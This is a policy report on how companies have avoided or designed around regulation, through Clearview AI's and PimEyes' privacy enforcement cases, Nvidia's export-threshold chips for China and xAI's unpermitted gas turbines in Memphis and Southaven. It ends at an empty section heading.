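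| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in France and delete it | Not carried out, no payment known |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million | Penalty for not carrying out the first order | No payment known |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Erase the complainant's data and name an EU representative | No compliance known |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop the violations or pay up to about €5 million more | No payment known |

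According to noyb, Clearview did not appeal any of the EU decisions and ignores them, and the authorities have found no way to enforce them. noyb campaigns against Clearview, but the company's own comments are consistent with this account. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reported that Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable".

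Clearview's EU fines total €95.7 million, more than two-fifths of what the company was worth in January 2024, by an estimate that a US court later accepted. The fines have not deterred Clearview because they are so unlikely to be collected, and the second French penalty did not make collection more likely.

The Dutch authority also warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview's service is illegal, according to Out-Law's *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*. A Dutch police force cannot ignore such a warning as easily as a company in New York can. The warning can keep Clearview out of the Dutch market, but it does not remove Dutch faces from the database.

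### Clearview's defence

Clearview's first argument is that it has no office or customers in Europe. After the UK fine, its lawyers said it "does no business in the UK at this time", according to the law firm Travers Smith. It previously had UK clients, including the Metropolitan Police and the Ministry of Defence. Between June 2019 and March 2020, UK clients on free or trial access ran 721 searches.

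Even without those trials, the argument is incomplete. The GDPR covers a company outside Europe if it offers goods or services to people there, or if its use of their data relates to monitoring their behaviour within Europe. The second condition applies wherever the company's customers are, so Clearview also has to argue that it monitors nobody. On this view, Clearview stores photographs and returns matches, and the police officer who makes the search does any monitoring.

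Clearview's police clients work for foreign states, and European data protection law does not regulate how a country such as Brazil investigates crime. Finally, Clearview argues that its work for these clients must also be outside the law, because a British regulator that restricted the database would in effect be restricting foreign police.

This last argument is the strongest, because a deletion order from London could make a foreign investigation harder. But the campaign group Privacy International objects in *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* that if the argument succeeded, a state could put a private company beyond the reach of data protection law by hiring it to do intrusive work. DeepSeek later offered Italy only the simpler claim that European law did not apply to it.

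### The UK case

The UK is the only European country where Clearview has contested a fine in court. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, announced a provisional fine of £17 million in November 2021. It cut this to £7,552,800 after taking account of some of the company's arguments, according to Simmons & Simmons' *UK Information Commissioner’s Office (ICO) fines Clearview AI £7.5m* (2022). On 29 June 2022, Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions. The tribunal considered jurisdiction first, holding a three-day hearing in November 2022 and issuing its decision almost a year later.

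On 17 October 2023, the First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview, holding that the activities of foreign governments, and Clearview's service to them, fall outside the law's subject matter. But it agreed with the ICO that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring, because its clients monitored people and depended on its database to do so. That brought Clearview within the law's territorial scope. The law firm Slaughter and May drew attention to this finding, which extends the law to a company whose customers do the monitoring.

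The ICO applied for permission to appeal in November 2023; the First-tier Tribunal refused, but the Upper Tribunal, the next court up, granted it in January 2025, according to the updates to the ICO's *Information Commissioner seeks permission to appeal Clearview AI Inc ruling* (2023).

The Upper Tribunal reversed the decision on 6 October 2025, upholding three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal. It disagreed mainly about a clause that excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law". The judges held that this covers only activities over which member states kept control when they gave the EU its powers. It does not exempt a private company just because its work overlaps with what a foreign state does. The judges decided this point in the ICO's favour, although they rejected the ICO's own reading of the clause as too wide.

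The Upper Tribunal interpreted monitoring more broadly than the lower tribunal had. It held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can count as monitoring if somebody may later use the data to profile a person, even if no human is watching at the time. This matters beyond face search because many companies gather personal data in bulk from the web before anyone has decided whom to look up.

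The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and whether £7.55 million was the right fine, with a direction to treat the ICO as having jurisdiction. Before that hearing, Clearview obtained permission in December 2025 to go to the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

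The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three grounds of appeal, relying on Privacy International's written argument because Clearview's was not available. Clearview disputes that it monitors anyone, that its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and that the law can cover services to foreign states. Privacy International argues that if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people, the appeal must fail regardless of the third ground, because the company does not claim a state's immunity for its own activities. No judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

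Clearview told the court that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images carried data on where the photograph was taken, so it probably can't pick out UK residents with any confidence. If it had to delete every face that might be British, it could lose much of the database it sells to its customers, none of whom are in Britain. Clearview therefore stands to gain far more by defying a deletion order than it could earn in the UK.

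The claim is also hard to reconcile with the remark that the Dutch decision is unenforceable, because an unenforceable order would not end a business. Clearview may be less sure of its safety than its public comments suggest. It may also have decided that winning in London was worth the legal fees, since the British and EU laws are worded mostly the same and a favourable ruling would help it dispute the EU fines.

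### Collecting the money

Even if the ICO wins in the Court of Appeal, Clearview will not have to pay the fine yet. Clearview could seek to appeal to the Supreme Court. The First-tier Tribunal would then have to decide the substance of the case, and it could reduce or cancel the fine. No tribunal has yet ruled on whether the fine was justified, more than four and a half years after the ICO imposed it.

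If the ICO won a final decision, the fine would become a debt that English courts could enforce, but only against property within their reach. Clearview had no corporate presence in the UK when the ICO acted, so the regulator would have to ask an American court for help. Under a long-standing rule, courts do not collect another country's penalties. Most US states have also adopted a uniform act on recognizing foreign money judgments, which expressly excludes fines. No US court or agency is publicly known to have helped a European authority collect from Clearview.

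European regulators and campaigners have therefore turned their attention to Clearview's managers. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was looking at whether it could hold them personally liable. On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. EU countries can set criminal penalties for GDPR breaches, and Austria has done so for some. noyb argues that the managers could face jail, especially if they travelled to Europe.

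Even if Clearview has nothing to lose in Europe, a criminal case would threaten managers who want to travel there. Prosecutors can also seek cooperation across the EU, which a data protection authority cannot do in the same way. But a criminal complaint, which anyone can file, only asks prosecutors to investigate. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) reports that the Austrian data protection authority chose not to fine Clearview and ordered it only to erase one complainant's data and name a representative. Prosecutors would need to show that conduct the regulator had not even fined was a crime.

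### Where Clearview gave ground

Clearview left Canada in July 2020, while federal and provincial privacy commissioners were investigating it, and gave up its contract with the national police. The commissioners published their findings against it in February 2021. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec later ordered it to stop collecting their residents' images and to delete those it held. Clearview challenged these orders in court, and it was still litigating in Canada in October 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*.

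Clearview complied with the part that was easier for it. Leaving Canada meant losing some police customers, while deleting Canadian faces would have meant working out which faces were Canadian, the same problem it had in Britain.

Clearview conceded more in the United States, mostly because of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get consent before collecting people's biometric data. People affected can sue without waiting for a regulator, for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. At $1,000 each, one violation for each of a million Illinois residents would cost $1 billion. Facebook had already paid $650 million to settle a case under the same law.

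The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in an Illinois court and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois law. It also required the company to let Illinois residents opt out of searches. The federal appeals court ruling *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (7th Cir. 2026) notes that Clearview has since sold only to federal and state agencies and their contractors. Where new biometric laws required it, the company has extended the opt-out to other states, including California and Virginia, or stopped doing business in the state.

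Federal courts in Illinois handled a separate group of lawsuits on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in Clearview's database. The first settlement talks failed because the company could not afford a large cash payment. According to the Seventh Circuit, the retired judge who mediated attested that Clearview could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. Before any court had ordered it to pay, investment and government contracts had "dried up during the litigation", according to a court filing quoted in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*.

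The two sides agreed instead on a payment worth 23% of the company, due if Clearview sold shares to the public, merged or was sold. At a valuation of about $225 million, this was worth roughly $52 million. A court-appointed official could also choose to sell the stake or, by 30 September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Each person in Illinois would receive ten shares of the money, each person in California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one.

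The settlement did not require any change to Clearview's business. State attorneys general objected to this in court. *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, by Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented two objectors, argues that the victims would in effect have to endorse the conduct they had sued over, because they would receive more money if Clearview grew. The lawyers for the class answered that a trial might have bankrupted the company and left their clients with almost nothing.

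A district court approved Clearview's class-action settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit overturned it on 13 July 2026. The judges objected that nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people due to receive a single share. They found nothing inherently wrong with paying victims in equity or with leaving the company's business practices unchanged. All eight of the original class representatives had refused to support the settlement, and the lawyers had replaced them. The case went back to the district court, so the plaintiffs have not been paid.

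The American cases therefore achieved less than the settlement terms suggest. Courts with full power over Clearview changed whom it sells to, but they have not stopped it from collecting faces. Clearview also lacks the money to pay a large judgment, and that would still be true if every European fine could be enforced against it. This is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described, and it adds to the difficulty of collecting fines from a company abroad.

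### PimEyes and its addresses

PimEyes, which began in Poland, lets anyone who subscribes upload a photograph and receive links to web pages showing the same face. Clearview offers police a similar service. After the German news site netzpolitik.org published critical reports in 2020, PimEyes moved first to the Seychelles and then to Belize, according to netzpolitik.org's later interview with the company's owner, *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*. The two Polish founders sold the business in 2020. Fortune's *After Clearview, more bad actors in A.I. facial recognition might show up* (2021) found that in March 2021 the PimEyes website listed its operator as Face Recognition Solutions Ltd, with an address on the island of Mahé in the Seychelles.

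The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg (LfDI) opened proceedings against PimEyes in May 2021, according to its announcement, *Gesichtserkennung* (2021). Giorgi Gobronidze, a security scholar from Georgia, then bought PimEyes from a team in Belize. The regulator said he had not answered its questions, while Gobronidze said no letter had reached his lawyers. In a reply dated 1 November 2022, PimEyes said that it processes only public images and cannot link them to identifiable people. The authority began proceedings to fine the company that December, according to CEDPO's *Data Protection Weekly 51/2022* (2022).

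The claim about identification is hard to accept, since customers pay PimEyes for links that often lead to a name. Gobronidze made a better point when he told netzpolitik.org that software can't tell whether a white face on a Japanese website belongs to a European. Clearview would have the same difficulty picking out British faces. This explains why a face-search company might find a deletion order hard to obey, but it doesn't justify collecting the faces in the first place.

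A second German authority, in Hamburg, took even longer and did less. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, complained to it in July 2020. By August 2022 it was saying that it could not enforce a decision. It closed the case in November 2025, although it considered PimEyes unlawful. It only sent an information letter, on the grounds that PimEyes seemed to be in Dubai and did not respond to enquiries, according to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*.

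PimEyes had left Poland before any German authority opened formal proceedings, so its first move was a response to bad publicity and perhaps to the expectation of a case. It is unclear how much of the business ever moved. noyb says that Hamburg apparently never checked the addresses on the PimEyes website, and in October 2023 noyb sent the Hamburg authority information from the Polish company register about an address still in use in Poland. Uber had to move its cars by truck to change regulators, but an online company can change the country named on its website and leave the regulator to find out whether anything else has changed.

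PimEyes changed its product under Gobronidze. He said it had stopped showing social media results, put search results behind a paywall and let anyone opt out, and that it had lost customers as a result. It also blocked Russia, Iran and Syria for political reasons. Blocking Germany would have been just as easy and cost little, since he recalled only 86 German subscribers. But it would not have satisfied the German authorities, because the law protects the people in the photographs wherever the searcher is.

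### What the authorities could reach

Clearview's headquarters, agency customers and investors are in the United States, and so are the courts that could seize its property. It made concessions there after lawsuits it could not safely ignore. It also had police customers in Canada, and gave them up. By the time European regulators fined it, Clearview had no European business left to protect, so it had nothing to gain by paying.

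Unlike Clearview AI, PimEyes still had paying customers in Europe, and it needs other companies to handle their payments and run its service. *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026) reported that Marx sued the Hamburg authority on 30 April 2026, with support from noyb and the Chaos Computer Club. noyb says the authority could freeze PimEyes' funds in Europe, order its service providers to delete data or proceed directly against Gobronidze. Hamburg has tried none of these measures. If Marx wins, the authority will have to reconsider the complaint.

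## Nvidia's chips redesigned around export limits

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, so it is mainly a supplier to AI developers. It is included here because the US limits on its sales to China depended on published numbers, as some laws on AI models now do. Nvidia twice designed chips for China that fell below the limits. After the US government stopped sales of the second design in April 2025, Nvidia lobbied, and within a year it could apply to sell a far more powerful chip.

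Nvidia could not use Clearview's defence. Nvidia is based in California, and US export controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with US technology, including those that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia. Violations can bring criminal charges. In the earlier calculation, p was high, so Nvidia had good reason to study what the rule still allowed rather than defy it.

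### The two limits of October 2022

In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips, the A100 and the newer H100, to China. A general rule followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, intelligence and surveillance. It would by default refuse most licence applications.

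The rule covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a computing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of each operation. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists the second as a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

The second limit mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, and slow links leave chips idle. Because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, it exempted fast chips with slow links, such as those in gaming computers.

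The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The government had in effect set its limit at the level of a product already on sale. Nvidia then lowered the data exchange rate, which mattered less to its customers than computing performance. The A800, announced in November 2022, kept all of the A100's computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, which followed in 2023, matched the H100's performance for AI work but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

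Good engineers could work around the slower links. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. It also described software it had written to keep the chips busy while data travelled between them. By then the H800 had been off the legal market for more than a year, but the chips already in China still worked.

### The formula of October 2023

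A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced in a press release that it was removing the bandwidth limit, so slow links would no longer exempt a chip from the controls. According to Export Compliance Daily, the bureau explained that chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

The new rule gave the performance scale a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a clearer definition:

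TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Multiplying by the bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so both give nearly the same TPP. If the results differ, the highest one is used as the chip's TPP.

A manufacturer could get around a limit on each chip by selling several smaller chips that add up to a forbidden one. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes a second measure, performance density, as a way to pre-empt this. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 3,956, but its performance density would still be 19.4.

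The strictest controls cover data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The table compares Nvidia's chips with these thresholds, using the company's published specifications for 16-bit operations and a silicon area of 826 mm² for the A100 and A800 and 814 mm² for the other chips.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
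|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. The chip is far below the TPP limit of 4,800, but the rule's limits on a lower band of chips shaped its design. According to Export Compliance Daily, that band covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is about 9% below 3.2. Nvidia kept the density low by using silicon as large as the H100's and disabling or slowing much of it.

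The H20 therefore has only 15% of the H100's computing performance, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. When running a finished model, though, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, because the chip must read much of the model from memory to produce each word. The formula does not include memory, and the H20 has more of it than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (4 terabytes per second against 3.35).

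### The H20 licence and the revenue share

In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit to let China do AI work, she would control its export the next day. Nvidia still sold the H20 to China for more than a year before the government told it, on 9 April 2025, that the chip now needed a licence. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, both of which the formula had left out.

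The change was expensive because Nvidia had made the H20 for a single market. The company first estimated a loss of up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments, and eventually recorded a charge of $4.5 billion. If a company tailors a product closely to one country's rule, a change in that rule can leave it with goods it can't sell anywhere else.

Nvidia couldn't solve this problem with another small adjustment, since the government had shown it would block a chip by name. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued publicly that the controls had failed because they handed the Chinese market to local rivals such as Huawei, and he made the case to President Trump in person. About three months after stopping the exports, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume them (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

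In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for permission to make them. The administration argued that the chip was outdated and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That could justify allowing the sales, but it doesn't explain the payment. If the H20 endangered national security, it is hard to see how giving the government a share of the revenue reduced the danger.

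### The H200 and China's refusal

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same computing performance as the H100 and more memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times that of the H20. The government formally changed its policy in January 2026 and began to consider applications individually, subject to security conditions. This followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

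The January policy had its own limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second. These are just above the specifications of the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD with a TPP of about 20,900. The government was willing to let such chips through, whereas it had set its 2022 limits at the level of a chip it wanted to stop.

Washington also replaced the 15% revenue share with a 25% tariff. Lawyers had questioned the revenue share because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Under the new arrangement, the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States before going on to China, and the tariff applies when they enter the United States, so it is formally a tax on imports.

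Officials still had to approve each licence. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The US government cleared ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Beijing then held up the trade. It had already discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, which Nvidia denied building in. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, the following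 month, but each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026)).

A company can design a chip to stay within a numerical limit, but China objected to depending on American chips at all, and no version of the H200 could meet that objection. Nvidia also had much less influence over officials in Beijing than over those in Washington.

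### The position at the end of 2026

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne carried a report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price.

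Kress was in charge because Huang had resigned on 12 November, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, following an intervention by Trump. Nvidia has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

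Megaspeed's business suggests that remote access is a larger gap in the export limits than any redesigned chip. The company rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) quotes a congressman who complained that controls on physical exports did not apply to this kind of access. A Chinese developer could therefore use chips over the limit without importing them, a form of regulatory arbitrage by the customer. Whether all such arrangements were lawful is in dispute.

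A new US rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide companies based in China or certain other countries with a combined total of more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), the equivalent of 758 H200s. The rule counts linked data centres that operate together as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing its chips between two buildings. It also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

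The rule again gave companies an incentive to design around a number. On the day it took effect, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to check whether the government might count their sites together, and to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers. Following this ordinary legal advice could either keep Chinese access genuinely small or produce a set of data centres that each stay just below 12 million.

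Congress may go further. CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that the House has passed a bill on remote access, and that its Speaker, Mike Johnson, said agreement was growing on limiting chip exports to China.

### Lawful design or creative compliance

Nvidia defended the A800 by saying that the chip met the government's clear test and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. This defence has considerable merit, because a company can use a published limit to determine what it may sell, and a government that wants to stop all useful AI chips can set a lower one. In its answers to public comments, the bureau said it had chosen "focused controls" so as not to impair civilian trade, which implies that it expected sales of chips below the limit. It also said that companies' compliance programmes "are designed to follow the rules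 as they are written" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023)). The bureau was explaining why it could not rely on company diligence in place of regulation, but its remark also fairly describes what Nvidia did.

The opposing view is based on the rule's stated purpose, which was to keep advanced computing from China's military and surveillance agencies. The government limited link speeds only as a means to that end, and within a year it concluded that chips below its limits still served the uses it feared.

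The H800 fits the definition of creative compliance closely, because it kept all of the performance that mattered most for AI and lost only part of its link speed. The H20 fits less closely, because Nvidia gave up 85% of the H100's computing performance, a real sacrifice for training, but kept what the chip needed to run models well. The regulators who wrote the formula had concentrated on training. Running models became more important later, when developers began to improve them by having them work through problems at length, so by 2025 allowing sales of the H20 was a larger concession to China than it had seemed in 2023.

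### Laws that count training computation

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both use the total number of operations in training to identify the most capable models, with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold, and training it on 17 trillion would exceed it. A developer could stop at 16 trillion and lose very little quality.

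AI developers could follow the H800's example in a less obvious way, by staying under a training-compute threshold while improving the capabilities that concern lawmakers. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model reason for longer before it replies. Both can add a lot of ability for relatively little training compute. SB 53 counts later rounds of training, but this closes only part of the gap. Training methods also improve every year, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through even if nobody tries to avoid it.

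Regulators can respond to such redesigns by keeping the power to restrict chips below the performance threshold, as the US government did with the H20. The drawback is that this discretion can encourage lobbying. Nvidia focused on engineering while the rule was a formula, but once its sales depended on official discretion, it lobbied more and won permission to sell its customers a much better chip.

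Nvidia was almost certain to be refused permission to sell chips above the export limit, and it stood to lose billions of dollars in sales. By contrast, a developer whose model passes a training threshold can still sell it after meeting duties such as testing and reporting. The largest developers are unlikely to train less just to avoid these duties, which cost them little compared with what they would lose by offering a weaker model than their competitors. Smaller companies near the threshold have more reason to stay below it.

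Chips are also easier to check than training compute. A buyer or an official can measure how fast an H20 runs, and Nvidia has to publish the chip's specifications to sell it. The amount of computation used to train a model is recorded mainly in the developer's own files. A company that wanted to stay under a training threshold might not need to redesign anything, because it could choose a counting method that gives a lower total, and the regulator would have to find the discrepancy.

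## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wanted hundreds of megawatts of electricity quickly to run its Nvidia chips, so it brought in its own gas turbines. It ran them without air permits, first in Memphis, Tennessee, from the summer of 2024, and then in Southaven, Mississippi, from 2025. Local regulators in both places accepted that temporary turbines needed no permit. In October 2026 a federal judge rejected a central part of that argument, but no court or agency has found that xAI broke the law.

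### The permit rule and the exemption

Under the US Clean Air Act and the state plans that carry it out, a company must get a permit before it starts building a new stationary source of air pollution. The rules are stricter for a major source, in this case one that could emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. Its owner must use computer modelling to show that the air will stay within federal standards, and must install the best available pollution controls. The public can comment before the regulator decides.

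The main pollutants at issue are nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The usual control is selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn the oxides into nitrogen and water. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reported that operators often design these systems to remove more than 90% of the oxides, so a turbine without one may emit ten times as much as a turbine with one.

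Mobile sources don't need this kind of permit. They include vehicles and "nonroad engines" such as portable generators, but a portable engine can lose its nonroad status if it stays in one place for a year. xAI argued that its turbines needed no permit unless they ran for a year, according to *Musk faces another lawsuit over data center power* (Wittenberg, 2026).

The federal definition is a problem for xAI because it excludes engines already covered by the EPA's emission standards for stationary equipment. Those standards cover all but small gas turbines, and they count a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it sits on a trailer. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation that later sued xAI, makes this argument in its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The brief adds that one turbine model common at Southaven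 is almost 100 feet long, weighs more than 200,000 pounds and stands on a concrete pad.

### Memphis

Memphis's chamber of commerce announced xAI's first data centre in the city, Colossus 1, on 5 June 2024, and turbines began to arrive soon afterwards. On 1 August, lawyers for local opponents asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's air permits, but the department had none. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. This chronology comes from *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, published by the Southern Environmental Law Center, the opponents' lawyers.

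In April 2025 the law center photographed 35 turbines from the air. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 were running. The center then took thermal images that showed more than 30 in operation. The center is not neutral, but heat from an exhaust stack is fairly direct evidence that a turbine is running.

On 17 June 2025 the center gave xAI 60 days' notice that the NAACP intended to sue. xAI then removed every turbine that lacked a permit, and the NAACP did not file that lawsuit. By then the oldest turbines had been there for about a year, so xAI's claimed exemption was about to run out anyway.

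The county granted the permit on 2 July 2025. It covers 15 turbines, limits their emissions of several pollutants and requires catalytic controls. It does not cover the other 20 turbines or address the year xAI ran turbines without permission. According to the law center, the health department also took the position in this decision that companies may run temporary turbines without a permit.

The center appealed on behalf of the NAACP and a local group. The local air pollution board heard the case for seven hours that December, and several members voiced serious concerns about the department's decisions. But the board dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning no live dispute remained. As a result, nobody has ruled on whether xAI's first year in Memphis was lawful.

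### Across the state line

On 16 July 2025, the day of the appeal in Memphis, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven. The site is about a mile from Colossus 2, xAI's second data centre, across the border in Tennessee. As with Uber's move to Arizona, a different state's officials would decide what permits the company needed. But xAI moved only the source of its electricity, and the Clean Air Act applies in both states. xAI may not have been trying to avoid Tennessee regulators, since Shelby County had already accepted the exemption and an old power plant site has practical advantages.

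On 25 July, xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the planned turbines. Four days later, the department agreed in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt because they were "mobile" (fixed to trailers) and "temporary" (xAI intended each one to stay for less than 12 months). The first three were on the site by 1 August.

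xAI had therefore consulted the regulator before it built anything, but about an exemption rather than a permit. MZX Tech did apply for a permit on 22 August, for a different set of turbines that it would install later. Meanwhile the exempt plant grew.

| Date | Turbines in Southaven | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | Emails from xAI's consultant to the state |
| September 2025 | 18 on site or planned | Emails from xAI's consultant |
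| December 2025 | 27 | Emails from xAI's consultant, then aerial photographs |
| April 2026 | 33 | Aerial photographs |
| June 2026 | 57 | Press report |
| July 2026 | 59 | Regulators' emails |

The counts up to December come from the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which reproduces the emails, and the April figure comes from the NAACP's later brief. The June figure comes from Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and the last figure from Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026).

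The state applies the 12-month limit to each turbine and relies on the company's stated intention, so xAI could in principle keep a plant running for years by swapping turbines. The NAACP calls this a perpetual exemption "on an installment plan".

Mississippi approved the permit in March 2026, allowing 41 turbines. The law center says nobody spoke in xAI's favour at a three-hour public hearing three weeks earlier. According to MZX Tech's modelling, the permitted plant would emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP's expert calculated that the 33 turbines already there could emit about 2,500 tons, roughly six times as much from fewer machines. The expert's figure is a maximum, not a measurement, but the gap suggests how much the permit process can change a plant's design.

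Opponents challenged this permit too. On 9 April, the law center announced an appeal, arguing that the state had relied on faulty data that understated the pollution (*Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi*, 2026).

### The EPA's two positions

In January 2026 the EPA revised its emission standards for gas turbines. In explaining the revision, it wrote that it had historically regulated combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources rather than nonroad engines. The law center took this as confirmation that temporary turbines need permits.

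Before January, xAI could say that it had relied in good faith on the state's letter. That excuse is weaker for the turbines it added afterwards, when the number in Southaven more than doubled, though Mississippi still held that no permit was needed.

The EPA read the law as requiring a permit but did not enforce that reading against xAI. In July 2026 its administrator, Lee Zeldin, backed the Justice Department's attempt to end the NAACP's lawsuit, as Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*. The EPA's decision not to enforce the rule left private plaintiffs as the only ones trying to do so in Southaven.

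### The case for the turbines and the case against

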